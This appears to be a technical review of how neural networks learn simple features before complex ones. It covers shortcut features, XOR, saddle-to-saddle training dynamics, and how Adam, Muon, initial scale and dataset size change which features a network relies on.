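At $\gamma_c = 0$, the best value of $\gamma_s$ is $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, as in Lemma 5.1. Minimising the formula for a large fixed $\gamma_c$ gives $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, so the shortcut's contribution falls only by half, although Qiu and colleagues write that it falls to zero as $\gamma_c$ grows without limit. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it drops from 2.2 to 1.1, which agrees with the rise and partial fall in the simulations of LaBonte and Muthukumar. At $\lambda = 0.4$ only 0.2 remains, which may be why the shortcut seemed to fade at that level. The shortcut's share of the output still tends to zero in every case because $\gamma_c$ keeps growing, but that growth is extremely slow under the logistic loss.

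LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a shortcut slows the learning of the true feature, but only when the shortcut is linear, the true feature is XOR, and the correlation is extreme. Their theorem does not vary the shortcut's complexity, so the claim that easier shortcuts cause longer delays still depends on experiments and on calculations that assume part of the outcome.

The proof gives less support to the claim that the two features are not always learned in separate phases. Both features start to change in Phase Ia, but the shortcut is so far ahead by the end of Phase Ib that the two look well separated. The staircase experiment is better evidence, because the network learned both features at the same time.

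In simulations, networks retain the shortcut, and separate groups of neurons carry the two features, but neither result has been proved. Qiu and colleagues expect the separation of the groups to be particularly hard to prove.

### Stopping early

Stopping early does not produce a network that uses XOR in this setting. Under an extreme correlation, the signal weights stay close to their random initial size throughout the run that Theorem 3.2 covers. A checkpoint from the first few steps scores about 50% on the minority, compared with nearly 0% later, but only because its predictions are still random. On balanced data, random predictions and the shortcut both score 50%.

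Later checkpoints are better when the minority is larger. The one-neuron model misclassifies every minority example before the crossing and classifies them all correctly afterwards, so the crossing is also the earliest useful time to stop training. In the parity experiments, too, the network reached high accuracy on balanced data only long after it had learned the shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues found that retraining a checkpoint's last layer on balanced data always improved accuracy on the worst group, mainly by reducing the weights on the neurons that carry the shortcut. The gain was largest early in training, but early checkpoints also started from a poor baseline, so they were not necessarily the best ones. Before the neurons have found XOR, the hidden layer is close to a set of random features, and methods based on fixed features need on the order of $d^2$ labelled examples for this task.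 Random neurons help much less here than on the bare XOR square, where a few dozen are usually enough.

Early checkpoints can also help identify minority examples. Just Train Twice, a method for reducing reliance on shortcuts, trains a network briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as likely members of the minority, and then trains a second network with more weight on those examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first network has to train at least until the end of Phase I, because before that its errors may have little to do with the minority.

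Stopping too late also causes problems, because the errors disappear once the network learns the true feature. Sometimes there is no good time to stop. In the parity task, Qiu and colleagues could identify the minority well from an early network. But in the staircase task and a harder version of the dominoes images, the overlap between the flagged examples and the true minority (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) never reached 0.5. Giving the flagged examples more weight did not improve accuracy on the worst group.

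## Evidence that learned functions grow more complex, and how it fits with growing reliance on a few directions

Experiments since 2019 have found that networks learn simple functions first and more complex ones later. The XOR theory seems to describe the opposite, because it has the network depending on fewer and fewer directions as training continues. Tsoy and Konstantinov treat these as different subjects, since other work measures the complexity of the network's function, while theirs identifies the features of its hidden neurons. But the neurons make up the function, so one account should explain both when a network starts using a new direction and when the unused directions lose influence relative to the ones it uses.

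### Measurements on images, text and people

Networks start with simple, often linear models of their data. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace this finding to Kalimeris and colleagues (2019), among others. Refinetti and colleagues (2023) then defined "simple" in statistical terms. They trained networks on artificial datasets that matched real data increasingly closely. Early in training, these networks did about as well on real data as networks trained on it. The networks first used differences between the class means, then covariances (how pairs of inputs vary together), and only later statistics that involve three or more inputs.

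The shortcut data from the previous section fit this scheme. The shortcut is a difference in means, because the third coordinate is usually positive in one class and negative in the other. XOR is a difference in covariances, because both classes have a mean of zero in the first two coordinates, which always have opposite signs in the positive class and the same sign in the negative class. A network that learns means before covariances should therefore learn the shortcut before XOR.

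Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones. In one test, they edited photographs from one CIFAR-10 class so that the means and covariances of the pixels matched those of another class, while changing each picture as little as possible. A network that recognised the original object would almost never choose the second class. Yet early in training, every model they tested chose it well over 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. For one architecture, ConvNeXt, the rate peaked at over 40% after about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps.

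Another test used noise images that matched a class's means, or its means and covariances, but had no other structure. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on the means-only images than on those that also matched covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training classified these noise images better than real ones.

Accuracy on the artificial images later fell, often to below chance. This decline is the main finding that Belrose and colleagues added to the earlier work. Low-order statistics alone no longer produced the right answer, so the networks had done more than add higher-order statistics to what they already used. Their reliance on the simplest cues, as measured with these images, therefore fell during training. It hardly changed on MNIST, probably because noise with the right means and covariances already looks like handwritten digits.

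Belrose and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the models' loss on text generated only from low-order statistics, which are the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words) and of adjacent pairs. The loss reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps and then rose until about step 1,000. After that it fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer the pattern from the preceding text. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, later studies added detail about the early part of training. Michaelov and colleagues (2025) found that predictions first track single-token frequencies, then pairs, then triples, and Chang and Bergen (2025) found that a subnetwork for pairs forms early in training.

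People learn in a similar order. Rubruck and colleagues gave 87 people and a ReLU network with 20 hidden neurons the same task of sorting eight cartoon bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs. Each useful feature predicted the label better than chance, but none predicted it for every bee. Both the people and the network learned the bees that followed a one-feature rule before the exceptions.

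The researchers measured complexity by sensitivity, the number of features that would each flip the answer if changed alone. A rule that reads only the wings has sensitivity 1 for every bee, and XOR of two features has sensitivity 2. Sensitivity rose during learning in both groups. Afterwards, people classified bees with one feature hidden. The analysis covered 20 people who had mastered a problem in which any of the three features could have served as the first rule. Those who had relied more on a feature during learning also relied on it more in this test. An early rule can thus still guide a person's answers after they have learned a more complex one, although this test did not include the network.

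### Small networks inside large ones

These measurements describe an order of learning without explaining it. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the solutions of narrower networks.

Suppose a network with one hidden neuron trains until its gradient is zero. It usually cannot fit the data, but small changes to its weights no longer lower the loss. A network with two hidden neurons can compute the same function if the second neuron copies the first and the outgoing weight is divided between them, or if all the second neuron's weights are zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient of this wider network is also zero. Under mild conditions this point is a saddle, because the extra neuron gives the wider network a way to lower the loss that the narrow network lacked. Repeating the construction turns the zero-gradient points of every narrower network into zero-gradient points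 of the wide one.

A second theorem describes the paths between these points. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A neuron at zero stays at zero, and two ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional. The number of effective units is the number of neurons left after merging identical or proportional ones and removing those at zero. As long as these relations hold, a wide network trains exactly like a narrower one. If a small disturbance breaks one of these relations, the network gains an effective unit and can move to a solution it could not reach before.

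Both theorems hold for any training data and for deep networks. In convolutional networks the units are kernels (small filters that the network applies across the image), and in attention layers they are attention heads. For linear networks, the number of effective units is the rank of the weight matrix.

The loss on the shortcut data has such a saddle at the balance described in the previous section, where the shortcut stops growing because the gradients from the majority and the minority cancel. If two neurons respond only to the shortcut and all the others are at zero, the gradient at this balance is zero for every weight. But a small neuron along one of the XOR directions would still grow, though more slowly than without the shortcut. A network that has learned only the shortcut is therefore at an intermediate stage, at least when the minority is large enough for XOR neurons to survive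 until then.

### Why only a few units grow at a time

Zhang and colleagues describe two mechanisms that keep a network from adding many units at once as it leaves a saddle, one for linear networks and one for attention.

In a linear network, the speed of growth depends on the direction. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of correlations between the targets and the inputs. While the weights are small, the outgoing weights $u_j$ and incoming weights $v_j$ of each neuron follow

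$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = \Sigma v_j, \qquad \frac{dv_j}{dt} = \Sigma^{\mathsf T} u_j.$$

Every neuron's weights grow like $e^{st}$ along a direction with singular value $s$, which measures the strength of the correlation there. Suppose the singular values are $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0.5$ and the weights start at 0.01. The stronger component reaches 1 at time $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, when the weaker one is only $0.01 \times e^{2.3} = 0.1$. In general, for initial weights of size $\varepsilon$, the weaker component is of order $\varepsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$ when the stronger one reaches 1, so starting at 0.0001 would leave it at 0.01. The layer then points almost entirely in one direction and acts like a single unit. At this early rate, the weaker component in the first example would reach 1 at about time 9.2.

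If the singular values are equal, the network learns both components at once. In simulations with equal singular values, only the initial plateau in the loss remained.

In linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the usual softmax step, growth speeds up as a unit gets larger. The simplest model gives each unit a single number $v$:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2, \qquad v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t}.$$

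A unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at $t = 99$, when one that starts at 0.009 has reached only about 0.08. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the second unit would still be 90% as large as the first.

This gap comes from the random initialization, not the data. Adding attention heads narrows the gap between the leading head and the next, so it should shorten the plateaus, whereas adding neurons should barely affect a linear network. Simulations confirmed both predictions. Zhang and colleagues also find that gaps between directions lead to low-rank weights, in which many units share a few directions, while gaps between units lead to sparse weights, in which most units stay near zero.

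ReLU networks resemble the linear case. The proofs about early training show that ReLU neurons grow exponentially at rates that depend on direction. Zhang and colleagues show the stages in simulations of ReLU networks, but they analyze growth rates only for linear and quadratic units.

### Proofs that cover the whole of training

The results about saddles and the routes between them are proved, but the claim that gradient descent follows these routes is partly heuristic. Zhang and colleagues analyse simplified equations near a saddle and argue that the network then stays close to the route. Their extensions to higher-order units and to deep networks are conjectures, and they do not know whether they have found all the saddles. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists analysing the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

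Complete proofs exist for simpler cases, such as two-layer linear networks. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that, in the limit of small initial weights and with time suitably rescaled, the network learns a component of the target with singular value $\sigma$ at time $1/(2\sigma)$. Between these times, it computes the target without the weaker components it has yet to learn. Biderman and colleagues mention a possible parallel in OpenFold, a model that predicts protein structures. Its early checkpoints produce approximately the best lower-dimensional versions of the final prediction, though it is unclear which theory of simplicity bias this supports.

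Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) give the first such proof for ReLU networks in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*. The proof assumes squared loss, orthogonal inputs, and the limit in which the initial weights go to zero. At each saddle, one new neuron becomes active, fits every remaining example that it responds to and that has the right sign, and then stops changing.

Their procedure for predicting the stages can be run by hand. Suppose there are five perpendicular unit inputs, all with a target of 1. One positive neuron initially responds to inputs 1 to 4, and another to inputs 3 to 5. While the weights are small, a neuron's growth rate is $\sqrt{k}/5$, where $k$ is the number of unfitted examples it responds to, so the two neurons grow at rates of 0.40 and 0.35. In units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the initial scale, the first neuron becomes active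 at time 2.5 and fits inputs 1 to 4. This leaves the second neuron with only input 5 to fit, so its rate drops to 0.2, but it keeps its earlier growth and becomes active at about 3.17.

Town and colleagues tested these predictions on a network of six neurons trained on 64 examples, and the loss fell at the predicted times. To fit all the data, the network needs at least one neuron for each example that responds to it with the right sign, which a random neuron does with probability ¼. By their bound, 31 neurons are enough for 64 examples with about 99% probability.

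Adding neurons one at a time produces a larger network than necessary, since two neurons could fit this kind of data, one for all the positive targets and one for all the negative ones. A random layer contains such neurons only if its width is exponential in the number of examples. In a layer of moderate width, each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining examples of its sign, so the number of active neurons grows like $\log n$ for $n$ examples. The total squared weight is still within a constant factor of the minimum when the targets are bounded and comparable in size.

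### Where the stages disappear

The tanh function is almost linear near zero, so a tanh network also aligns with a single direction early in training. But two tanh neurons with proportional weights of different lengths bend at different places, so they cannot merge into one. The layer therefore has more than one effective unit even when all its weights point the same way, and training has no tendency to reach the one-unit saddle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general.

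*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) supports this for the first escape in deep networks with a single output and smooth activations such as tanh. When the target combines several nonlinear features, the network begins to learn all of them together. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and two features lie at right angles with strengths 3 and 1, the network's correlations with them grow in a ratio of 3 to 1. The network moves along a single direction, the average of $yx$ over the data. This average points exactly along the shortcut on the shortcut data, but it is zero on XOR alone, and the theory does not apply there.

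Large random initial weights also remove the stages, because they put the network far from any state in which it behaves like a narrower one. The plateaus get shorter gradually as the initial scale increases. However, the size of the weights alone does not determine whether stages appear. When Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large weights that were nearly low-rank, the loss dropped quickly and then went through plateaus. When the initial weights already had the required rank, the loss fell smoothly even though the network ended with low-rank features, so a smooth loss curve does not prove that training was lazy.

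Some earlier studies reported that the complexity of the hidden layer rises and then falls during training. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) tested this on networks learning the product of three of their 5 to 11 input coordinates. They measured effective width, the number of linear dimensions needed to approximate all the neurons' responses to a given accuracy. Many successful runs showed no marked temporary rise, and those with small initial weights showed little or none. The estimates are upper bounds, so a low value is more informative than a high one. Effective width also differs from the number of effective units, because ReLU neurons with different directions can share linear dimensions.

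Singh and colleagues also prove that learning a rule can require a layer with more distinct responses than expressing it does. A layer can express a product of $k$ coordinates with only about $k$ neurons, regardless of the number of irrelevant coordinates. But if $k$ is at least 3, learning the product with noisy gradients requires the layer to start with a number of distinct responses that grows with the total number of coordinates. This is another reason neurons that are redundant at the end of training may have been useful earlier.

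### Simple patterns or frequent ones

Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks are biased toward frequent patterns, and that these just happen to be simple in natural data, but they do not test it. The question is hard to settle with natural images and text, because frequency and simplicity tend to go together in them.

Artificial data makes it possible to separate the effects of a pattern's frequency and its complexity. On the shortcut data at $\lambda = 0.1$, the XOR rule holds for every example and the shortcut for only 90%, but the network learns the shortcut first, so frequency alone cannot explain the order. Frequency does matter, though. Among XOR clusters of equal complexity, neurons for the largest cluster grow fastest, and in the orthogonal data of Town and colleagues, a neuron grows faster if it responds to more unfitted examples. In all these cases, the order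 depends on how strongly a pattern correlates with the label *through the response of a single small neuron*. This correlation is stronger for frequent patterns and for patterns that one neuron can detect alone. Whether it also predicts the order in natural data is an open question. Training on natural images or text in which a complex pattern was made more common than a simple one would help to answer it.

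### When a direction gains or loses share

The growth rate of a neuron can explain both the rise in complexity and the growing reliance on a few directions. For a balanced ReLU neuron it is, at any time in training,

$$\frac{d\ln|u_j|}{dt} = \frac{s_j}{n}\sum_i g_i\,y_i\max(\hat v_j\cdot x_i,\,0).$$

As before, $s_j$ is the sign of the outgoing weight, $\hat v_j$ is the neuron's direction, and $g_i$ is the current weight of example $i$ in the gradient. A small neuron grows relative to the large ones only if its rate is higher than theirs.

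At a saddle, the large neurons stop growing. Neurons pointing in any direction that would reduce the remaining errors still grow, so new neurons gain on the large ones and the function becomes more complex. Once the network fits all the data under the logistic loss, the large neurons grow again, because larger weights still lower the loss. On the four XOR points, no neuron then grows faster than those pointing in the four directions already in use. A neuron 20 degrees away from one of these directions grows about 40% more slowly if the outputs are equal, and it falls behind for as long as it points that way.

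Both effects can occur in the same run, as in the earlier example with unequal clusters. If one aligned neuron per point starts at size $10^{-7}$, the neuron for the largest cluster reaches 0.1 at time 92, the neurons for the two negative clusters at 111, and the last one at 138. The network goes from one effective unit to three and then to four. After that it has no errors left to correct, and any neuron outside the four directions loses share. In the symmetric data of Tsoy and Konstantinov, the four rates are equal and all four directions emerge together, so these intermediate stages do not appear in the theorem.

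Neurons pointing in new directions can continue to gain on the others after the network fits the data. Suppose the training set has two examples, both positive, at distance 1 from the origin and 150 degrees apart. A large neuron halfway between them classifies both correctly, with a response of 0.26 to each per unit of weight. A small neuron that points straight at one example has a response of 1 to it and 0 to the other. The small neuron's growth rate is almost twice as high, so it grows relative to the large one even though the network makes no errors. But if it starts at a thousandth of the large neuron's size, the large neuron has to grow about 1,700-fold before the small one catches up. Under the logistic loss, that would take far longer than any real training run.

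The formula for the growth rate follows directly from gradient flow, but no theorem for a general ReLU network covers both periods. Town and colleagues prove that units emerge one at a time, but under squared loss the neurons stop growing once they have fitted their examples, so the unused ones lose no further share. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove the later loss of share under the logistic loss, for XOR-like data and given their assumption about the four-neuron network. That the two results describe successive periods of the same training run is an inference, supported by the four-point calculation.

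This account also predicts that in a ReLU network trained from small weights with the logistic loss, the number of effective units will stop rising, within any realistic training time, soon after the network fits every example by a clear margin. If the number kept rising in run after run, the account would be wrong. It would also be in doubt if the loss stayed on a long plateau while the network computed a function that no narrower network could express. In the image networks of Belrose and colleagues, if accuracy on low-order images declined mostly after the training error had reached zero, the decline would be hard to explain by the arrival of new units.

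## Controlled experiments: changing the features, the optimiser and the amount of data

If a network first learns whatever makes a small neuron grow fastest, changing the features, the update rule or the number of examples should change what the trained network relies on. Several groups have tested this on datasets built for the purpose. Much of this research builds on work by Shah and colleagues, who made all features equally predictive of the label and varied only their complexity.

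### Slabs and the shuffling test

Their basic dataset has 50 coordinates. One is linear, with positive examples between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. The other 49 are slabs with five bands that alternate between the two classes (5-slabs). Any single coordinate is enough to classify every example correctly. A random rotation mixes the coordinates before training. The 50,000 examples are enough for a network to learn the slabs when the linear coordinate is missing.

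After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled the linear coordinate and measured how well the network's output still ranked positive examples above negative ones. They used the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC fell to about 0.5. When they shuffled all 49 slab coordinates instead, it stayed at 1.00 and the outputs hardly changed. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, as did a network with 2,000 hidden neurons trained on data with 249 slabs, and large image networks trained on MNIST digits stacked on CIFAR-10 photographs.

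A linear coordinate has fewer pieces than a slab, but the two classes also have different means on it, and networks tend to pick up differences in means first. A second dataset rules out this explanation by placing one 5-slab among 7-slabs. The bands are symmetric around zero, and the two classes have equal variance on every coordinate, so neither means nor variances distinguish the features. The networks still relied only on the 5-slab.

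Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset, the linear coordinate carries no information in 10% of examples, which limits it to 95% accuracy, while each 7-slab allows 100%. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of SGD settings for each network, with up to ten million updates. The best networks scored 94.0% to 94.9% on test data, and about 50% once the linear coordinate was shuffled. Their training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9% because they had memorised most of the uninformative examples instead of learning a slab that would have classified them all correctly.

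The shuffling test measures what a network's output depends on, but not whether a linear probe could find slab information in the hidden layer. Shah and colleagues applied it to finished networks, so it does not show the order in which the networks learned the features or whether their reliance on the simple feature grew. They stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01, so they would have missed any later change. In the basic dataset, no training example contradicts the simple feature, so a network has little reason to learn a slab except to enlarge its margin. The shortcut data of LaBonte and Muthukumar, by contrast, contain a minority of examples on which the shortcut fails.

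Pretraining on 7-slabs did weaken the bias. Shah and colleagues trained a network on 7-slabs alone, then replaced an unused slab coordinate with a linear one and continued training. The network still relied partly on the slabs but also learned to use the linear coordinate. When they started instead from an even mix of the pretrained weights and random ones, the network ended up using only the linear coordinate.

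### XOR with an easy way out

A network can learn a nonlinear solution even when a linear one would separate the classes. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) took the four XOR corners and added a third coordinate, equal to $\Delta$ for positive examples and $-\Delta$ for negative ones, so that for any $\Delta$ above zero the third coordinate alone separates the classes linearly. They trained a ReLU network of 128 hidden neurons on these four points, using squared error and very small initial weights. The network learned the linear solution only when $\Delta$ was above $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$. Below that, it learned the XOR pattern in the first two coordinates.

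The growth rates of single neurons explain the threshold. A positive neuron along the third axis responds to both positive examples with strength $\Delta$, so it grows at the rate $2\Delta/4$. A neuron that points at one corner, such as $(1, -1, \Delta)$, responds only to that example, but with strength $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$. The linear route is faster when

$$\frac{\Delta}{2} > \frac{\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}}{4}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \Delta > \sqrt{2/3}.$$

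Jarvis and colleagues reached the same condition by a different method. They compared two networks made of linear pathways that switch on for chosen examples, one with a pathway for each class and one with a pathway for each example. They could solve both exactly, and the loss of the ReLU network followed whichever was faster.

The route matters if the third coordinate later changes sign. A network that took the linear route then gets every example wrong. A network with four equal groups of neurons, one per training example, gives an output whose product with the true label is

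$$\frac{2 - 3\Delta^2}{2 + \Delta^2}.$$

This is positive for every $\Delta$ below $\sqrt{2/3}$, so a network that learned XOR still gets all four examples right. The margin is 1 on the training data, but it falls to 0.56 at $\Delta = 0.5$ and 0.03 at $\Delta = 0.8$. The shortcut of LaBonte and Muthukumar corresponds to $\Delta = 1$, which is above the threshold, and their irrelevant inputs slow the learning of XOR further.

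The switch between the two routes is clean only if the initial weights are tiny. At $\Delta = 0.7$, corner neurons grow at a rate of 0.39 and neurons on the third axis at 0.35. If the faster neurons grow 10,000-fold before the loss starts to fall, the slower ones end up about 35% as large. If the faster neurons grow only tenfold, the slower ones end up 77% as large. With ordinary initial weights, a network near the threshold would probably mix the two routes.

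### Adam and gradient descent

Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects learning on data from three Gaussian clusters. In one of their settings, the positive clusters are centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3) and the negative cluster at (−0.375, 0), each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A vertical line separates the classes well, but the best boundary bends around the negative cluster.

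In their proofs, Vasudeva and colleagues assume unlimited data, fixed outgoing weights and a loss that is linear in the output, so every example always has the same influence. Under gradient flow, all neurons turn toward the first axis, and the boundary is a straight line. For Adam, they analyse sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages. It moves every weight up or down by the same amount. Positive neurons settle 45 degrees above or below the axis, while negative neurons still end up on it. In a wide network, the resulting boundary is $3x_1 + |x_2| = 0$, which has the right kind of bend. They prove that this boundary makes fewer errors than the straight line when the clusters are far enough apart.

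For example, a positive neuron that points 45 degrees upwards responds to nearly all of the upper positive cluster and about 30% of the lower one, and the lower points partly cancel the upward pull. The push along the second coordinate is then about 73% as strong as the push along the first, by their formula for the gradient. Gradient descent therefore turns the neuron toward the first axis. As it turns, it responds to more of the lower cluster, which turns it further. Sign descent takes equal steps in both coordinates, so the neuron stays at 45 degrees.

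The gain in accuracy on this data was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The methods also differ less in some settings. With batches of 50 examples, Adam's boundary bent less than with the full dataset. If the clusters shrink to single points, gradient descent also leaves about 30% of the positive neurons pointing at one cluster, while under sign descent 59% settle at 45 degrees.

The gap was much larger on a version of MNIST with a shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues put a red patch on every 0 and a green patch on every 1 and 2, trained a two-layer network to tell 0 from the other two digits, and swapped the colours at test time. Accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. The SGD network's predictions matched those of a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, and the Adam network's did on 84%.

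They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on four standard benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the shortcut), MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the shortcut) and CivilComments (toxic comments, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut). The table gives accuracy on the worst group over four runs.

| Benchmark | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
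| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

Vasudeva and colleagues describe Adam as significantly better than SGD on all four benchmarks, but on the two image benchmarks the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, average accuracy also rose, from 73.0% with SGD to 83.7% with Adam, so SGD may simply have trained that language model badly.

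The most informative comparison uses the staircase functions of Qiu and colleagues, because it tracks the features over time. The true feature was a staircase of degree 8, and a single coordinate served as a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. At matched training loss, test accuracy was 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. With initial weights a hundred times smaller, it was 95.0% and 98.1%, so the gap also depended on the initial scale. Networks trained with either optimiser learned the shortcut early, but it stayed in the hidden layer with SGD and soon faded with Adam. At the end of training from the larger initial weights, a probe's predictions correlated with the shortcut at 0.81 for SGD and 0.20 for Adam.

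These results are hard to reconcile with an earlier finding by Shah and colleagues, who also trained networks with Adam and a similar method, RMSProp, and saw the same exclusive reliance on the simplest feature as with SGD. One likely reason is the random rotation of the slab data. Adam rescales each weight separately, which helps a weak feature only if that feature has its own weights. In the Gaussian data each feature is one coordinate, but after a random rotation every weight acts on all the features. Rotating the Gaussian data by 45 degrees, for instance, makes sign descent move the neuron in the example above back to the axis. Some other neurons would still settle away from the axis, so rotation may not be the whole explanation. Running both optimisers on the slab data with and without the rotation would settle the question.

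### Muon learns components together

Muon, an optimiser now common in language-model training, splits the gradient of each layer's weight matrix into singular directions and takes a step of the same size along each. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes how a version without momentum trains a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent learns the strong components first, but under this simplified Muon all components grow together, and a component with singular value $s$ is fully learned after a time proportional to $\sqrt s$. With singular values of 1 and 0.5, the weaker component is fully learned first, in 71% of the time the stronger one needs.

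To find out whether this helps against shortcuts, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position indicated the class. They then tested it on plain digits and on digits with the pixel of a different class. SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did. When the digit and the pixel disagreed, the final SGD network followed the digit more often, while the final Muon network followed the pixel more often. SGD reached the higher peak accuracy on plain digits when the pixel was dim, and Muon did when it was bright. Learning the strongest feature first helps when that feature is the true one but hurts when it is the shortcut. SGD could also beat Adam in this test, so Adam's advantage on other shortcut data is not general.

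The scores in the brightness comparison are each network's best at any point in training. Someone who wanted to stop training at that point would need plain digits to recognise it.

Learning everything at once led to worse generalisation on tasks with a shared structure. In one task, seven input encoders and seven output decoders share a hidden layer, and training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with SGD gave the right answers for all 49, while the one trained with the simplified Muon fitted the 14 just as well but failed on most of the others. In another task, a two-layer Transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The SGD version could also count in steps of −2, but the Muon version did this poorly.

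Yet Muon works well in practice. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, propose that noise from small batches restores the missing order. Muon in effect keeps the sign of the gradient along each direction and discards its size, so gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 both become +1. But if noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added before taking the sign, the results average about 0.08 and 0.16, so the average step is again roughly proportional to the gradient.

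They derive how the strength $\theta$ of a component in a two-layer linear network grows toward its target $\lambda$. The last column below gives the results of their equations for two components that start at 0.0001 and have targets of 1 and 0.5.

| Method | Growth of a component, up to a rescaling of time | Share of the weaker component learned when the stronger is half learned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $d\theta/dt = \theta(\lambda - \theta)$ | 2% |
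| Muon, full batch | $d\theta/dt = \sqrt\theta\,\mathrm{sign}(\lambda - \theta)$ | 100% |
| Muon, strong batch noise | $d\theta/dt = \sqrt\theta\,(\lambda - \theta)$ | 31% |

Noise therefore restores the order in which components are learned but not the long delays between them, as Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge. In their equations, adding layers strengthens the separation between components. With very many layers, noisy Muon behaves like gradient descent on a two-layer network.

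In a 20-layer version of a simpler linear model, trained on data generated from five non-zero coefficients, sign descent on the full dataset fitted the data with a dense and wrong set of coefficients. Sign descent with small batches or artificial noise recovered the right five. In an image Transformer trained with Muon on ImageNet, the query–key product in the attention layers had about 42% higher effective rank (roughly, the number of directions it uses) at the largest batch size than at the smallest. In a language model of 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when the learning rate was raised along with the batch size.

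None of these tests involves a shortcut, and small batches don't always remove the differences between Muon and SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues still found clear differences with batches of 64 in the pixel experiment and 14 in the task with shared encoders. Whether the noise is strong enough to remove the differences depends on its size relative to the gradient, which batch size alone does not determine. A direct test would repeat the pixel experiment with Muon at several batch sizes.

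### More data

In the description-length account of Marty and colleagues, the learner picks the rule that gives the shortest total code for the rule and the data, so more data favours more accurate rules. These rules can do better or worse when the data changes, depending on which features they use.

In an illustrative example, a shortcut predicts the label correctly for 90% of training examples. The true feature does so for only 95%, because some labels are wrong. A third rule reaches 99% by also using subtle marks that show where each example came from. The true feature takes 100 bits more to describe than the shortcut, and the third rule takes another 1,000 bits. The shortcut then gives the shortest code up to about 550 examples, the true feature from there to about 4,900, and the third rule beyond that. If the marks mean something different in new data, a learner that chooses the rule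 with the shortest code does worse on that data with 10,000 training examples than with 2,000.

Marty and colleagues built an image task with all three kinds of feature, in which the network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour is a simple cue, but its link with the label varies between image sources. A watermark in the last column of pixels comes from a set of patterns specific to each source, and the network has to memorise these patterns to use them. Larger sets make the watermark more complex. As the training set grew, the networks moved between features along the same path as the best compressor.

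A rule's description length depends on the learner, so the theory does not fix it in advance. Marty and colleagues estimate it with prequential coding, which adds up how badly a model predicts each new example as its training set grows. A feature that the network learns slowly therefore has a longer description length.

This matters for the noisy slab data of Shah and colleagues, where the linear coordinate leaves about 0.1 bits of uncertainty per label, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. A rule based on one 7-slab leaves no uncertainty, and its direction in 50 dimensions and six thresholds take only 560 bits at ten bits per number. A good compressor would therefore use the slab, but the networks used the linear coordinate and memorised the exceptions. The account fits this result only if a slab takes far more bits to describe for a network than in an ordinary code. It then predicts how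 features compete from how hard each one is to learn, but does not explain why a slab is hard to learn.

### Noisy parities in two architectures

Paren found a case in which more data made learning worse for a different reason. The label is the parity of a hidden half of the $d$ input bits. The network has to find the right half among 252 possibilities for 10 bits and 184,756 for 20, so longer parities are harder to learn. Flipping labels at random separately controls how well a parity predicts the label. By combining several parities in one input, experimenters can choose the difficulty and reliability of each feature.

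Paren trained three-layer multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, ordinary fully connected networks) and three-block Transformers at least five times per setting. The Transformers were less sensitive to noisy features than the MLPs and overfitted less, but they had difficulty learning long parities even when these predicted the label well and data were plentiful. The MLPs kept improving on long parities as the training set grew.

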